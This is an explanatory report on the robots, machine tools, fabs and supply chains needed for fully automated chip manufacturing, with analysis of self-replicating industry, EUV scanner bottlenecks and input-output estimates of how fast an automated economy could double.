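# Building the robots, tools and factories for fully automated chip manufacturing

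## How chips are made now, and what people still do

The semiconductor industry makes computer chips in factories called fabs. Machines do most of the routine production in a modern fab, and on an ordinary day nobody touches the silicon that will become a chip. But people still repair the machines, construct the buildings, and staff the firms that supply the equipment, silicon and chemicals. In fully automated chip manufacturing, AI and robots would do all of that too.

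Suppose AI could do all the thinking involved in making chips, including designing them, planning the factories, scheduling the work and diagnosing faults. To make chips without people, the industry would still need large numbers of robots, machine tools to cut and shape the robots' parts, new chipmaking equipment, and supplies of very pure materials. Nearly all of these now come from factories that need human workers. How long that dependence would last matters a good deal for forecasts of AI-driven growth, because AI runs on chips.

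### From blank wafer to finished chip

A chip begins as a small patch on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon about the size of a pizza. According to *How a semiconductor fab becomes real*, by the fab builder Exyte, fabs get their wafers from specialised manufacturers, which grow ultra-pure silicon crystals, then slice and polish them. The fab then builds microscopic structures on each wafer in layers, over hundreds of steps, until the wafer holds hundreds of chips.

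Process tools carry out these steps, and each does one kind of job, such as depositing a film or etching part of it away. Lithography determines where each feature goes on the wafer. IEEE's *Semiconductor device manufacture* describes a cycle in which a tool coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer, and exposes it to ultraviolet light in a pattern set by a mask. Developing the resist then leaves a stencil that shields some areas while the next tool etches or implants the rest. Many lithography tools use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Leading-edge fabs also use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which work at 13.5 nanometres and are the most expensive and scarcest tools in the fab. A wafer of advanced processors may go through the cycle 80 times or more.

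Repeating these steps for every layer takes months. *Semiconductor Fabs II*, an essay on how fabs operate, cites a trade-press figure of 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average. At that pace, a chip with 80 mask layers takes 80 to 120 days. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, says chips in general take 12 weeks on average and the most complex take more than six months. It says final assembly and testing add another four to eight weeks.

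A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so this work happens in a cleanroom, where filtered air flows down from the ceiling and wafers travel overhead in closed carriers, 25 at a time. Exyte holds the air temperature in the most sensitive areas to within a thousandth of a degree. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a building with four levels, three of which support the cleanroom. The level above it holds fans and air-conditioning. The sub-fab, directly beneath it, holds thousands of pumps, transformers and power cabinets, along with pipes that carry gases, liquids, waste and exhaust to and from the tools overhead. The lowest level holds the chillers, compressors, electrical panels and main pipes. A typical Intel fab has 1,200 process tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, so most of what can break is outside the cleanroom.

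### Four kinds of work

Making chips takes four kinds of labour: moving and processing wafers, maintaining the tools, building and equipping the fab, and making the tools and materials the fab uses. Automation has gone much further in wafer handling than in the rest of this work.

Robots have moved wafers in and out of tools for many years, and hoists on ceiling tracks carry them between tools. Industry insiders put front-end production (processing the wafers) at about 90% automated and back-end production (packaging and testing the chips) at about 80%, according to 金融界's *三星电子成立半导体工厂机器人团队，计划2028年启动内部部署* (2026), a Chinese summary of Korean reporting. It is unclear whether those percentages count steps, tasks or hours, which could change them a lot, so they are best taken as a sign that little routine handling remains for people. Software is also taking over some of the supervision. In March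 2026 a Samsung executive presented a system in which AI agents respond to a fault alert, diagnose the equipment and start the remedy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026).

Yet chipmakers still employ many people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, had 83,825 employees at the end of 2024, including 40,477 professionals and 24,404 technicians. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports that the total has since passed 90,000. An AI that could do all the thinking might replace much of the professionals' desk work, but it would not by itself replace the technicians or the engineers who spend part of their week working inside machines with hand tools.

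Much of this remaining handwork is maintenance. Process tools get fouled by the chemicals they use, parts wear, and settings drift, so fabs regularly clean and recalibrate the tools and replace parts, which the industry calls preventive maintenance. 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, lists tool upkeep, parts supply and facility operation as the jobs for which fabs still need people. The industry association SEMI reached much the same view in an April 2026 white paper. Shim writes in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* that more than 97% of the logistics for replacement components was never designed for robotic handling, so even a capable robot would often have to handle packages designed for human hands.

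In the summer of 2025, Korean industry groups surveyed 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. About half expected automating preventive maintenance to take ten years, and the average answer was 8.23 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. That average would mean late 2033.

SEMI, which writes industry standards, blames the delay on a lack of common standards rather than on the robots, because every toolmaker arranges its machines and data differently. Engineers closer to the work have given another reason. Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs* reports that Joel Warner of Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said at a 2024 trade show that robots still struggled to fit an O-ring (a rubber seal) or drive a screw. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better AI might improve dexterity quickly,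 but tools designed for human hands stay in service for years after someone designs better ones. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung has set up a robot team, which is expected to target preventive maintenance first, and plans to put robots to work from 2028.

### What it takes to build a fab

Fab construction is even further from automation, and it is an enormous job. The best-known figures come from *Strategic Planning to Building Competitive Fabs* (Blaschitz, 2025), a SEMI symposium talk by an executive vice president at Exyte, as reported by Semiconductor Digest. A large modern fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility itself. Building one takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, 83,000 tons of steel reinforcement and 5,600 miles of cable. The cleanroom covers 40,000 square metres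 and holds about 2,000 process tools, each with about 50 connections to power, gases, water and so on.

The magazine gives a total of "over 50,000" for those connections, which is too low, because 2,000 tools with 50 connections each make 100,000. Exyte itself describes a site with up to 2,000 tools as having well over 100,000 supply and disposal points, so the larger figure is the better one to use.

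Building one fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, or 15,000 to 20,000 years of full-time work at about 2,000 hours a year. Other estimates are similar. Intel speaks of 6,000 construction workers over three to five years, and 6,000 people working full time for three years put in 36 million hours. Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte of 6,000 to 8,000 workers over two to three years for a somewhat smaller fab. However, Intel and Exyte are probably drawing on a single project, because their quantities of concrete, cable and reinforcing steel are the same once converted to metric units.

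Before a new fab building can make chips, crews must bring in each tool, position it, connect it to power, cooling water, process gases, chemicals, exhaust and data, and tie it into the factory's control system. Exyte's *Tool Install on increasingly complex semiconductor projects* describes this as a separate engineering discipline that now often overlaps with the last stages of construction. One project to raise output at a new American memory fab took more than 850,000 hours of labour, according to Arcadis' *Global advanced semiconductor manufacturer*.

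Builders have found ways to save time, but few of these replace workers. Contractors used to do 20% to 30% of the labour on a fab off site, assembling pipework and equipment racks into modules in workshops, and customers now want half or more done that way. The work would be easier for robots to do in a workshop than on a building site, but for now human fitters do it there too. Robots on the building site mostly scan finished work so that engineers can compare it with the design, and an Exyte manager called even that "extremely, extremely slow" in 2024.

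### The factories behind the fab

By Exyte's figures, the facility accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of the price of a $20 billion fab. At least 70% of the price therefore goes to other things, chiefly process tools, which other companies make in their own factories. Some of these factories need much the same conditions as a fab. KLA, an American company that makes inspection equipment for chipmakers, built a plant in Singapore with a 46,000-square-foot cleanroom and strict vibration control, according to I-Connect007's *KLA Completes First Phase of US$200 Million Singapore Operations Expansion*. The toolmakers in turn rely on suppliers of lenses, pumps, valves and motors, and fabs also need wafers, gases and photoresist from other producers.

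It is hardest to tell how automated this fourth kind of work is, because it is spread across so many firms and trades. Headcounts give a crude idea. ASML, the Dutch company that makes every EUV scanner, has 44,027 employees, according to Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)*. That is more than half as many people as TSMC employed at the end of 2024. Many of them design machines or service them at customers' fabs, so the total is a poor guide to how many build scanners by hand. It also leaves out everyone at ASML's suppliers.

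### What "fully automated" means

News reports about automation usually cover only the first two kinds of work. Samsung reportedly wants unmanned fabs, with no people on the production floor, by 2030 (Saleem, 2026, *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*). It is also working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on common charging standards for fab robots (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for*). Building an unmanned fab would be remarkable, but an economy run by machines would need much more automation than that.

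In this report, a chip industry is fully automated only if it could keep producing chips, replace whatever wears out and add new capacity without human labour in any of the four kinds of work. A few people may stay on by choice, as long as the industry doesn't need them. An industry that relies on people to carry out physical tasks, even on step-by-step instructions from an AI, is not fully automated, because the work would stop if they left.

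If all human workers left, a fab that had automated only its wafer handling would run until its tools needed maintenance, and then output would fall. A fab with robots that could do the maintenance would last longer, until it ran out of spare parts, chemicals and blank wafers. If machines made those supplies too, the fab could run for years, but it could not replace a worn-out scanner, and nobody would build a second fab. The production floor could be equally empty at each of these stages, but the fab would still depend on human-operated capacity, meaning the factories, mines and building firms that cannot run without human workers.

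Closing these gaps involves a circular dependency. Robots would have to maintain the tools, build the fabs and assemble new equipment, but robots need chips, which are made in fabs. Once this cycle is running, it can sustain itself, but the first robots and tools have to come from factories where people work.

Each turn also takes time. Blaschitz described a very large fab in Taiwan that went up in about 20 months, and gave 34 months as the usual time in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permits and design to the start of wafer production. Processing the first wafers adds three to four months, and assembly and testing add one or two, so the first usable chip takes about two years in Taiwan and three and a half in the United States. These times are for experienced human builders, and robots might be faster or slower. The first robots could use chips from existing fabs, so the wait applies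 only to chips beyond what those fabs can supply.

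## What a chip industry must make for itself to run without people

Factories run by people can supply the first robots and tools, but a chip industry that runs without people has to make all the later ones. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its inputs that a self-reproducing industry can make. With 100% closure, the industry needs only raw materials and energy from its surroundings. If closure is even slightly lower, such as 99%, the industry stops growing unless it can get the missing inputs elsewhere.

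*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the record of a 1980 NASA summer study, divides closure into three kinds. Qualitative closure means the industry can make every kind of part it contains. Quantitative closure means it can make enough of each, and throughput closure means it can make them fast enough.

Suppose a factory contains 1,000 electric motors and has a year to build a copy of itself. If none of its machines can wind a motor, it lacks qualitative closure and cannot complete the copy. If it has a winding machine that wears out after 800 motors, it lacks quantitative closure, and the copy is 200 motors short. If the machine lasts but takes three years to wind 1,000 motors, the factory lacks only throughput closure and can still copy itself every three years. A gap in throughput therefore slows growth, while either of the other gaps stops it unless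 someone outside supplies the missing parts.

### Von Neumann's machine and its free parts

The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who began to study self-reproducing machines after the Second World War. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts until it has built a copy of itself, then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. He described this machine only informally. His rigorous proof was for a more abstract model, a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours.

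Von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines answered the logical objection that a machine can only make things simpler than itself. It did not address how an industry would make its own parts, because his definition assumes an indefinitely large supply of every kind of part (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

So how impressive a self-copying machine is depends on what it starts with. The NASA team gave the example of a working robot beside a row of robots that are finished except for a fuse. When it plugs a fuse into its neighbour, it has, in a sense, reproduced. The team proposed a development programme of increasingly difficult steps, starting close to this easy case. A robot would first build a copy of itself from ready-made parts, and then make other products from such parts. Later it would start from metal bars and sheets, and eventually from ore and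 soil. A robot factory that buys its motors and chips is still near the beginning of that programme, even if nobody works there.

### A factory for the Moon

The NASA team then sketched a factory that could start from soil. It would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and make 100 tons of its own components per year, enough for one copy. The team assumed 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly deliver that much, and one year as a reasonable trial figure. According to Freitas and Merkle, the goal was for the factory to supply all of its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily all of its own information, since people on Earth could direct the work. An AI that could do all the thinking would remove the need for those people.

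The Lunar Manufacturing Facility team never showed that the factory could make all its own parts. That would have required listing every screw, spring and gasket in a machine of about a million parts. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix on the facility, estimates that such a list would take tens of thousands of hours even for a simple system. It argues instead that a few processes, mainly casting and laser machining, can make the kinds of part found in most machines. This makes it plausible that the factory could make its own brackets and shafts, but is little evidence that it could make chips.

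A complete list might not be finite, because every machine that fills a gap needs new parts of its own. According to the team, the list grows forever if each part on it requires, on average, one or more new parts, and stays finite if the average is below one. An average of 0.5 makes the final list twice as long as the original, and an average of 0.9 makes it ten times as long.

Existing industry is good evidence that the list converges. Freitas and Merkle quote the space researcher George Friedman's point that the factories of the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories. They also cite Ford's River Rouge complex, which took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out cars, though that example covers only the parts of the cars, not those of the presses and furnaces that made them. Critics have objected that an economy of factories also depends on people. Freitas and Merkle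 reply that a system that makes all its own structure is self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That is fair as a definition, but people in today's chip industry also do manual work, so existing industry does not show that machines could manage without them.

Even if full closure is possible, the last few percent require much more raw material. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needed. More than 90% closure would take 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for the team's own design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5% to 10% as "vitamin parts", named after the vitamins that a body needs but can't make.

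### Chips as vitamins

Chips are the obvious vitamin to import. Making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment, which is why Friedman put them at the top of everyone's list. The NASA team nonetheless included a chip plant in the seed. The main report gives its mass as 3 tons and the appendix as 7 tons, with a power draw of about 20 kilowatts. The appendix credits its figure to a personal communication.

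*Automated Space Manufacturing Facility* (1982), another chapter of the same study, rules out conventional photolithography in space. Photoresist consists largely of hydrocarbons, which are rare on the Moon and break down in space, and lunar soil contains only traces of many other elements that the process needs. The chapter instead proposes patterning and treating the silicon with beams of ions, electrons and laser light, but acknowledges that this needs more research.

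The steel reinforcement alone in a large modern fab weighs about 12,000 times as much as the heavier version of the lunar chip plant. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the lunar plant only had to supply chips for 100 tons of machinery a year, and chips were far simpler in 1980. Even so, the 7-ton figure looks more like a placeholder than an estimate.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed starting smaller. Their first set of machines, which includes three humanoid robots, weighs 7.7 tons and can't copy itself. People on Earth operate the robots remotely to build a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, and later generations improve. In the main case, a new generation follows every two years and the process takes about 20 years. Earth sends 12 tons of equipment in total if the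 lunar factories run at half speed, or 41 tons at full speed.

In this plan, the lunar industry starts making its own chips late. Earth supplies complete electronics at first, and later only the chips. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics locally, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. The fourth generation builds lithography machines, which contain chips from Earth, and dust-free laboratories to house the machines. The first lunar chips would have fewer transistors in the same area than chips from Earth, and engineers would design the other machines to work with them.

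Metzger and colleagues put these percentages into their spreadsheet model as targets rather than deriving them from it. The model calculates production time from the weight of the parts and an average assembly time per machine, with no separate estimate for lithography. The team expected that, after a couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines as easily as people do, but the model provides little evidence for this.

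In the model, if the chips keep coming from Earth, imports grow exponentially along with the industry, and within a few decades even tiny chips become too expensive to launch. For example, a 100-ton industry with 99% closure by weight needs one ton of imports to double. After seven doublings it weighs 12,800 tons and needs 128 tons of imports for the next one, which is more than the whole industry weighed at the start. NASA's advice to import the hardest parts therefore makes sense while the industry is small, but much less so if it keeps doubling.

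On Earth, shipping a chip costs very little. The limit there is how many chips, tools and parts human-operated plants can make.

### How the first round gets made

The circular dependency between robots, chips and fabs doesn't prevent automation, because the world already has plenty of all three, made with human labour. Once existing factories have supplied the first capable robots, those robots can take over jobs in the same factories one at a time. People can keep doing the rest, so no step requires a robot that only another robot could build.

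A small version of this is decades old. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where 100 people would supervise robots making other robots. Fanuc expected to need 200 people once the plant had expanded, less than a tenth as many as ordinary machine factories with the same output. The need to get the plant's first robots from elsewhere was not an obstacle.

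The autonomous sector's seed investment is the goods that human-operated industry supplies to start and enlarge it. Designers of lunar factories keep the seed small because every ton is expensive to launch. On Earth, the seed could include the output of thousands of factories, if their owners will sell it, so the NASA figure of 100 tons is no guide to the size of the seed there. An autonomous sector on Earth could also stay well short of full closure for years and buy what it can't make.

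A chip industry without people would also need fewer kinds of input than industry does now. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on automated growth, points out that mines and factories without workers need no staff lunches, driver's cabs or payroll systems (part 3 covers such savings). These savings would not remove the difficult parts of making a chip.

### If people must still do one task in 20

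A partly automated sector could still run short of people, but Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this would not matter much at first. If people must still do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before the sector needed more workers.

Suppose 100 people share 20 tasks equally, with five on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, which frees 95 people. If they all move to the remaining task, it has 100 workers instead of five, and output can rise 20-fold before the sector has to hire anyone. In general, if people still do a share *h* of the original work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*h*. At one doubling a year, roughly the pace Binder expects, 20-fold growth takes a little over four years. Binder thinks someone will probably have automated the last task by then.

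The share has to be measured in hours of work, not the number of tasks. At TSMC, for example, technicians made up about 29% of the workforce at the end of 2024. If machines took over everyone else's work and all the other employees retrained as technicians, the company could grow only about 3.4-fold, or less than two doublings, before it had to recruit. However, TSMC could recruit from other industries, and Binder is considering the whole economy, where the pool of freed workers would be far larger.

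His argument also depends on those workers being able to do the missing task. An accountant can't service an etching tool without training, but many people could learn, and AI could guide them. They would need tools and somewhere to work, which the automated part of the economy could often provide. The premise is reasonable for ordinary manual work, though retraining would take some of the four years.

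Some economists expect the remaining tasks to matter more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" limit the growth from automation. In their preliminary account of American growth, past automation helped mainly by replacing slowly improving people with rapidly improving machines. Tasks left to people miss out on that improvement. But Coey suggests, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that better machines may also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks. If new tools tripled what each worker could do in Binder's last task, output could grow 60-fold instead of 20-fold.

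### If the missing input is a machine

Labour can move between industries. The same person can tighten bolts in a car plant this year and in a fab next year, so automating 19 other industries would free many workers for chipmaking. It would not free any EUV scanners, which do only one job and have no substitute on the chip layers that need them. ASML makes all of these scanners and has no large reserve of idle production capacity to draw on.

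Freed workers could still help if scanner factories were short of people, but much less if the shortage were of optics, test equipment or staff with years of experience. Many inputs lie between these extremes. For example, a lathe that cuts car parts can often cut robot parts, so factories could switch some machine tools to the new work, although Binder expects machine tools to be scarce at first too.

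Existing scanners are more flexible than the factories that make them, because their owners could switch them from phone chips to robot chips. If a quarter of their output already went to the autonomous sector, switching the rest would give that sector four times as many chips without any new scanners. This applies Binder's arithmetic to scanners, but the gain is available only once. After that, making more chips requires more scanners or better use of each one.

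Suppose there are 50 fabs, each new fab needs ten scanners, and human-operated plants deliver 50 scanners a year. The world can then add only five fabs a year, however many robots are available to build them. If deliveries stay constant, the number of fabs rises in a straight line and its percentage growth shrinks towards zero. If deliveries grow, the growth rate of fabs gradually approaches that of deliveries. The numbers in the table are invented, and the 20% is a continuous rate.

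| | Constant scanner deliveries | Deliveries growing 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 fabs, growing 10% a year | 50 fabs, growing 10% a year |
| After 10 years | 100 fabs, growing 5% a year | 210 fabs, growing 18% a year |
| After 20 years | 150 fabs, growing 3% a year | 1,390 fabs, growing almost 20% a year |

If each fab needs *k* scanners, and scanner deliveries start at *S* a year and grow at rate *g*, the number of fabs after *t* years is *F* + (*S*/*kg*)(e^(*gt*) − 1), where *F* is the number at the start. After enough time the exponential term dominates, so the number of fabs grows at rate *g*. The number of robots does not appear in the formula. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be about 1,000 times as many after ten years, but in the faster case there would be only about four times as many fabs.

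Wear also limits how many scanners can run at once. If each lasted 20 years, deliveries of 50 a year could keep at most 1,000 running, enough for 100 fabs.

Robots could change this result by raising *g*, perhaps long before they could build a whole scanner. For example, they might take over some assembly or build new halls for the scanner factory. Once the autonomous sector could make complete scanners as fast as it needed them, this limit would disappear. Growth would then depend on the next slowest input that still came from human-operated plants, perhaps a mirror, a chemical or a pump.

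Such limits are easy to miss in economy-wide data. Binder's estimates use a table of 402 American industries, too few to list every kind of machine separately. The table can show that the economy makes plenty of machinery even when one essential machine is scarce.

### Ways round a shortage

The example assumes that every fab needs a fixed number of scanners, which is too strict. Engineers could use each scanner for more hours, waste fewer wafers, or design chips with fewer layers that need EUV. If they halved the number of scanners per fab, the same deliveries would equip twice as many new fabs. But a one-off saving like this raises the number of fabs without changing their long-run growth rate. To raise that rate, engineers would have to keep finding savings. If scanner numbers grew by 20% a year and the useful output of each scanner by 15%, chip output would grow by about 35% a year, and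 its doubling time would fall from about three and a half years to two.

Stockpiles run out quickly if demand keeps doubling. Suppose plants deliver 50 scanners a year, and buyers want 50 in the first year and twice as many each year after that. A reserve of 500 scanners, equal to ten years of deliveries, would run out before the end of the fourth year. The reserve might still be worth having, since four years could be long enough to automate part of scanner production.

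Older chip processes offer a more lasting solution. Many of the chips in a robot, such as those that drive motors or read sensors, don't need the finest patterns, so fabs can make them with deep ultraviolet tools. Metzger and colleagues made a similar choice for the Moon, accepting cruder chips so that local production could start earlier. An autonomous sector on Earth could likewise build simpler lithography machines first and reach full closure sooner, but with worse chips.

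Falling back on older processes would help only if robots could build the simpler machines sooner, or if human-operated plants could expand production of them faster. Otherwise the industry would just be waiting for different machines. It might also have enough chips to move its robots' arms but too few to run the AI that controls them. Accelerators, the chips specialised for training or running AI, benefit most from leading-edge processes, and those made with older processes need more silicon and more electricity for the same computation.

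## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

An industry with full closure can grow without outside help, but it may still grow slowly. If its machines take ten years to make as much machinery as they contain, the industry takes about seven years to double, even if every new machine starts work immediately.

We can estimate this speed for a whole economy from government statistics. The estimates below are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for fast growth. Shifting to that mix from today's would take several more years.

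### A two-industry example

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

Imagine an economy with only two industries, metal and machinery. The table shows who gets their output, in billions of dollars a year.

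| | Metal industry | Machinery industry | Consumers | Replacing worn-out machines | New capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Machinery | 0 | 0 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

Making each dollar of machinery uses up 50 cents of metal. Suppose that producing a dollar of metal a year takes $2 of installed machinery, and producing a dollar of machinery a year takes $1. The economy then has $300 billion of machinery. If a tenth of it wears out each year, replacements take $30 billion of the output, consumers take $55 billion, and only $15 billion goes into new capacity, so the economy grows by 5% a year.

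Now suppose that robots do all the work for free and the owners reinvest everything. Metal is useful only for making machinery, so an economy that makes $100 billion of machinery a year needs $50 billion of metal. The two industries each need $100 billion of installed machines, or $200 billion in total. Replacements take $20 billion a year, which leaves $80 billion for new capacity. The economy now grows by 40% a year and doubles in about 1.7 years.

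The factories work exactly as before. Growth is eight times faster because consumers no longer take most of the output and because the economy makes less metal relative to machinery.

### The von Neumann growth rate

Nobody can find the best mix of hundreds of industries by inspection. Von Neumann, whose work on self-copying machines came up earlier, also showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything, now called the von Neumann growth rate.

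The calculation starts from the fact that all output must go somewhere:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* (d*x*/d*t*) + *c*

- *x* is the list of each industry's output, in dollars a year.
- *A* is a table of materials and parts. Its entry for row *i* and column *j* gives the dollars of product *i* that industry *j* uses up per dollar of its own output.
- *B* is a table of capital. Its entries give the dollars of product *i* that industry *j* must have installed per dollar of yearly output.
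- *D* is a table of wear. Its entries give the dollars of product *i* that industry *j* needs each year for replacements, again per dollar of output.
- d*x*/d*t* is how fast each output is rising, and *c* is what people consume. The equation leaves out foreign trade.

For the fastest growth, set *c* to zero and let every industry grow at the same rate *g*, so that *x* = *v*e^(*gt*). Here *v* is the mix of industries, which stays fixed, and *t* is time in years. The equation becomes:

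(*I* − *A* − *D*) *v* = *g B v*

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *v* unchanged. The left side is the output that remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. The equation is equivalent to *v* = *g M v*, where *M* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*.

This is an eigenvalue problem, which means finding a mix that *M* scales without changing its proportions. If every industry depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees exactly one such mix with all outputs positive. This mix corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of *M*, and *g* is one divided by that eigenvalue. In the metal and machinery example, the rows of *M* are (1.25, 0.625) and (2.5, 1.25). The largest eigenvalue is 2.5 years, so *g* is 0.40 a year, the same as before.

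### What American data give

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the United States in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The official table for 2017, the latest available, covers 402 industries. He used the 398 that are tracked as both producers and products, and added data on each industry's buildings and equipment. He also added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, bringing total capital to $34 trillion.

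If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the von Neumann growth rate would be 0.61 a year, so the economy would double in 1.1 years. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction rises from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%.

Labour would not be free, because someone has to build the robots and the computers that run them. In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000, works nearly around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. For the computing, he assumes a server with eight accelerators that costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The 130 figure comes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain plausibly takes 10^15 operations per second. These costs reduce growth only slightly, to 0.56 a year.

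Fab construction shows why the effect is so small. Building a fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, or about 8,750 people working full time for two years. On Binder's assumptions, about 2,200 robots and 67 servers, costing roughly $95 million in total, could replace them. That is less than half a percent of the price of a $20 billion fab, and the robots and servers could do other work afterwards.

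If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.33 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. That price would be very pessimistic for robots, but it is well within the uncertainty for computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

Running plants for more hours would raise the growth rate. Many factories stand idle at night and at weekends, and the Census Bureau asks them how much they could produce in an emergency, with no limits on working hours but realistic breaks for maintenance. At those production levels, the central growth rate rises from 0.56 to 0.79 a year. Binder expects robot-run plants to do at least this well, which seems reasonable for most factories. Fabs have less to gain because they already run day and night.

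### Mines, power plants and waiting times

Binder then makes two corrections that lower the estimated growth rate. The first accounts for the poorer ores that a growing economy has to mine. The effect is small for metals. He estimates that even at ten times today's scale, iron mining would need at most 1.4 times as much capital per ton, and copper mining about 3.3 times. Over the first several doublings, poorer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 per year.

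Fuel matters more, because building a capital stock four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants running at emergency levels and at the costs expected for 2030, an all-electric economy would grow at a rate of 0.50 a year on nuclear power, or 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high.

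His main estimate is milder than either of these. He doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels together, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year.

The second correction is for waiting. Capital does nothing while builders are still putting it in place, and in a fast-growing economy that is expensive. If all capital takes *L* years to come into use, an economy that would otherwise grow at rate *r* grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

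*g* = *r* e^(−*gL*)

With *r* at 0.79 and a delay *L* of half a year, *g* is 0.59. Binder's full calculation with the same delay gives 0.58, so the simple formula works well. Short delays slow growth only a little, but once the delay is comparable to the doubling time, better machines barely speed up growth, which then depends mostly on *L*.

For the main estimate, he assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The average wait is shorter than the construction time because builders install much of the capital near the end. The table shows the annual growth rate as he adds each correction, with doubling times in brackets.

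| | Plants run as now | Plants run at emergency levels |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| With delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

The last row uses a standard economic rule for how much a society should save, which sets growth at (*g* − *ρ*)/*η*. Here *ρ* is how heavily people discount the future, and *η* is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's results fit a *ρ* of 10% a year and an *η* of 1.5. Actual saving could be much higher, for example if countries were racing each other, and he considers that likely.

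Other rich countries give similar results. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser table of 45 industries. Without Britain and Ireland, whose data have problems, the rates average 0.54 a year and range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

All these numbers assume today's production methods, and Binder regards them as conservative. In part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he assumes factories can drop what they need only for human staff, choose cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, and return to older methods that used more labour and fewer machines. His central estimate of the growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling every four to eight months. Much of the gain comes from the older methods, because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery. With free labour, its growth rate would have been more than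 twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. Returning to older methods may work for steel, but fabs have no comparable ones because nobody made chips in 1947.

### Two shorter routes to a year

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar answer with much simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note has "bn" for both). At that rate, they would take about two years to produce new capital worth as much as what they already had. Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen the estimate to account for construction time and the cost of robots, and shorten it because robots can work at night and AI managers might make factories two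 to four times as productive. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

The starting estimate of two years is a little too long because it ignores growth during that time. If factories reinvest their output continuously, a ratio of 2.6 to 5.4 means a growth rate of 0.48 a year and a doubling time of 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out and needs replacing each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. The final estimate of one year therefore depends heavily on the assumed gain from AI management, for which the note gives only indirect evidence.

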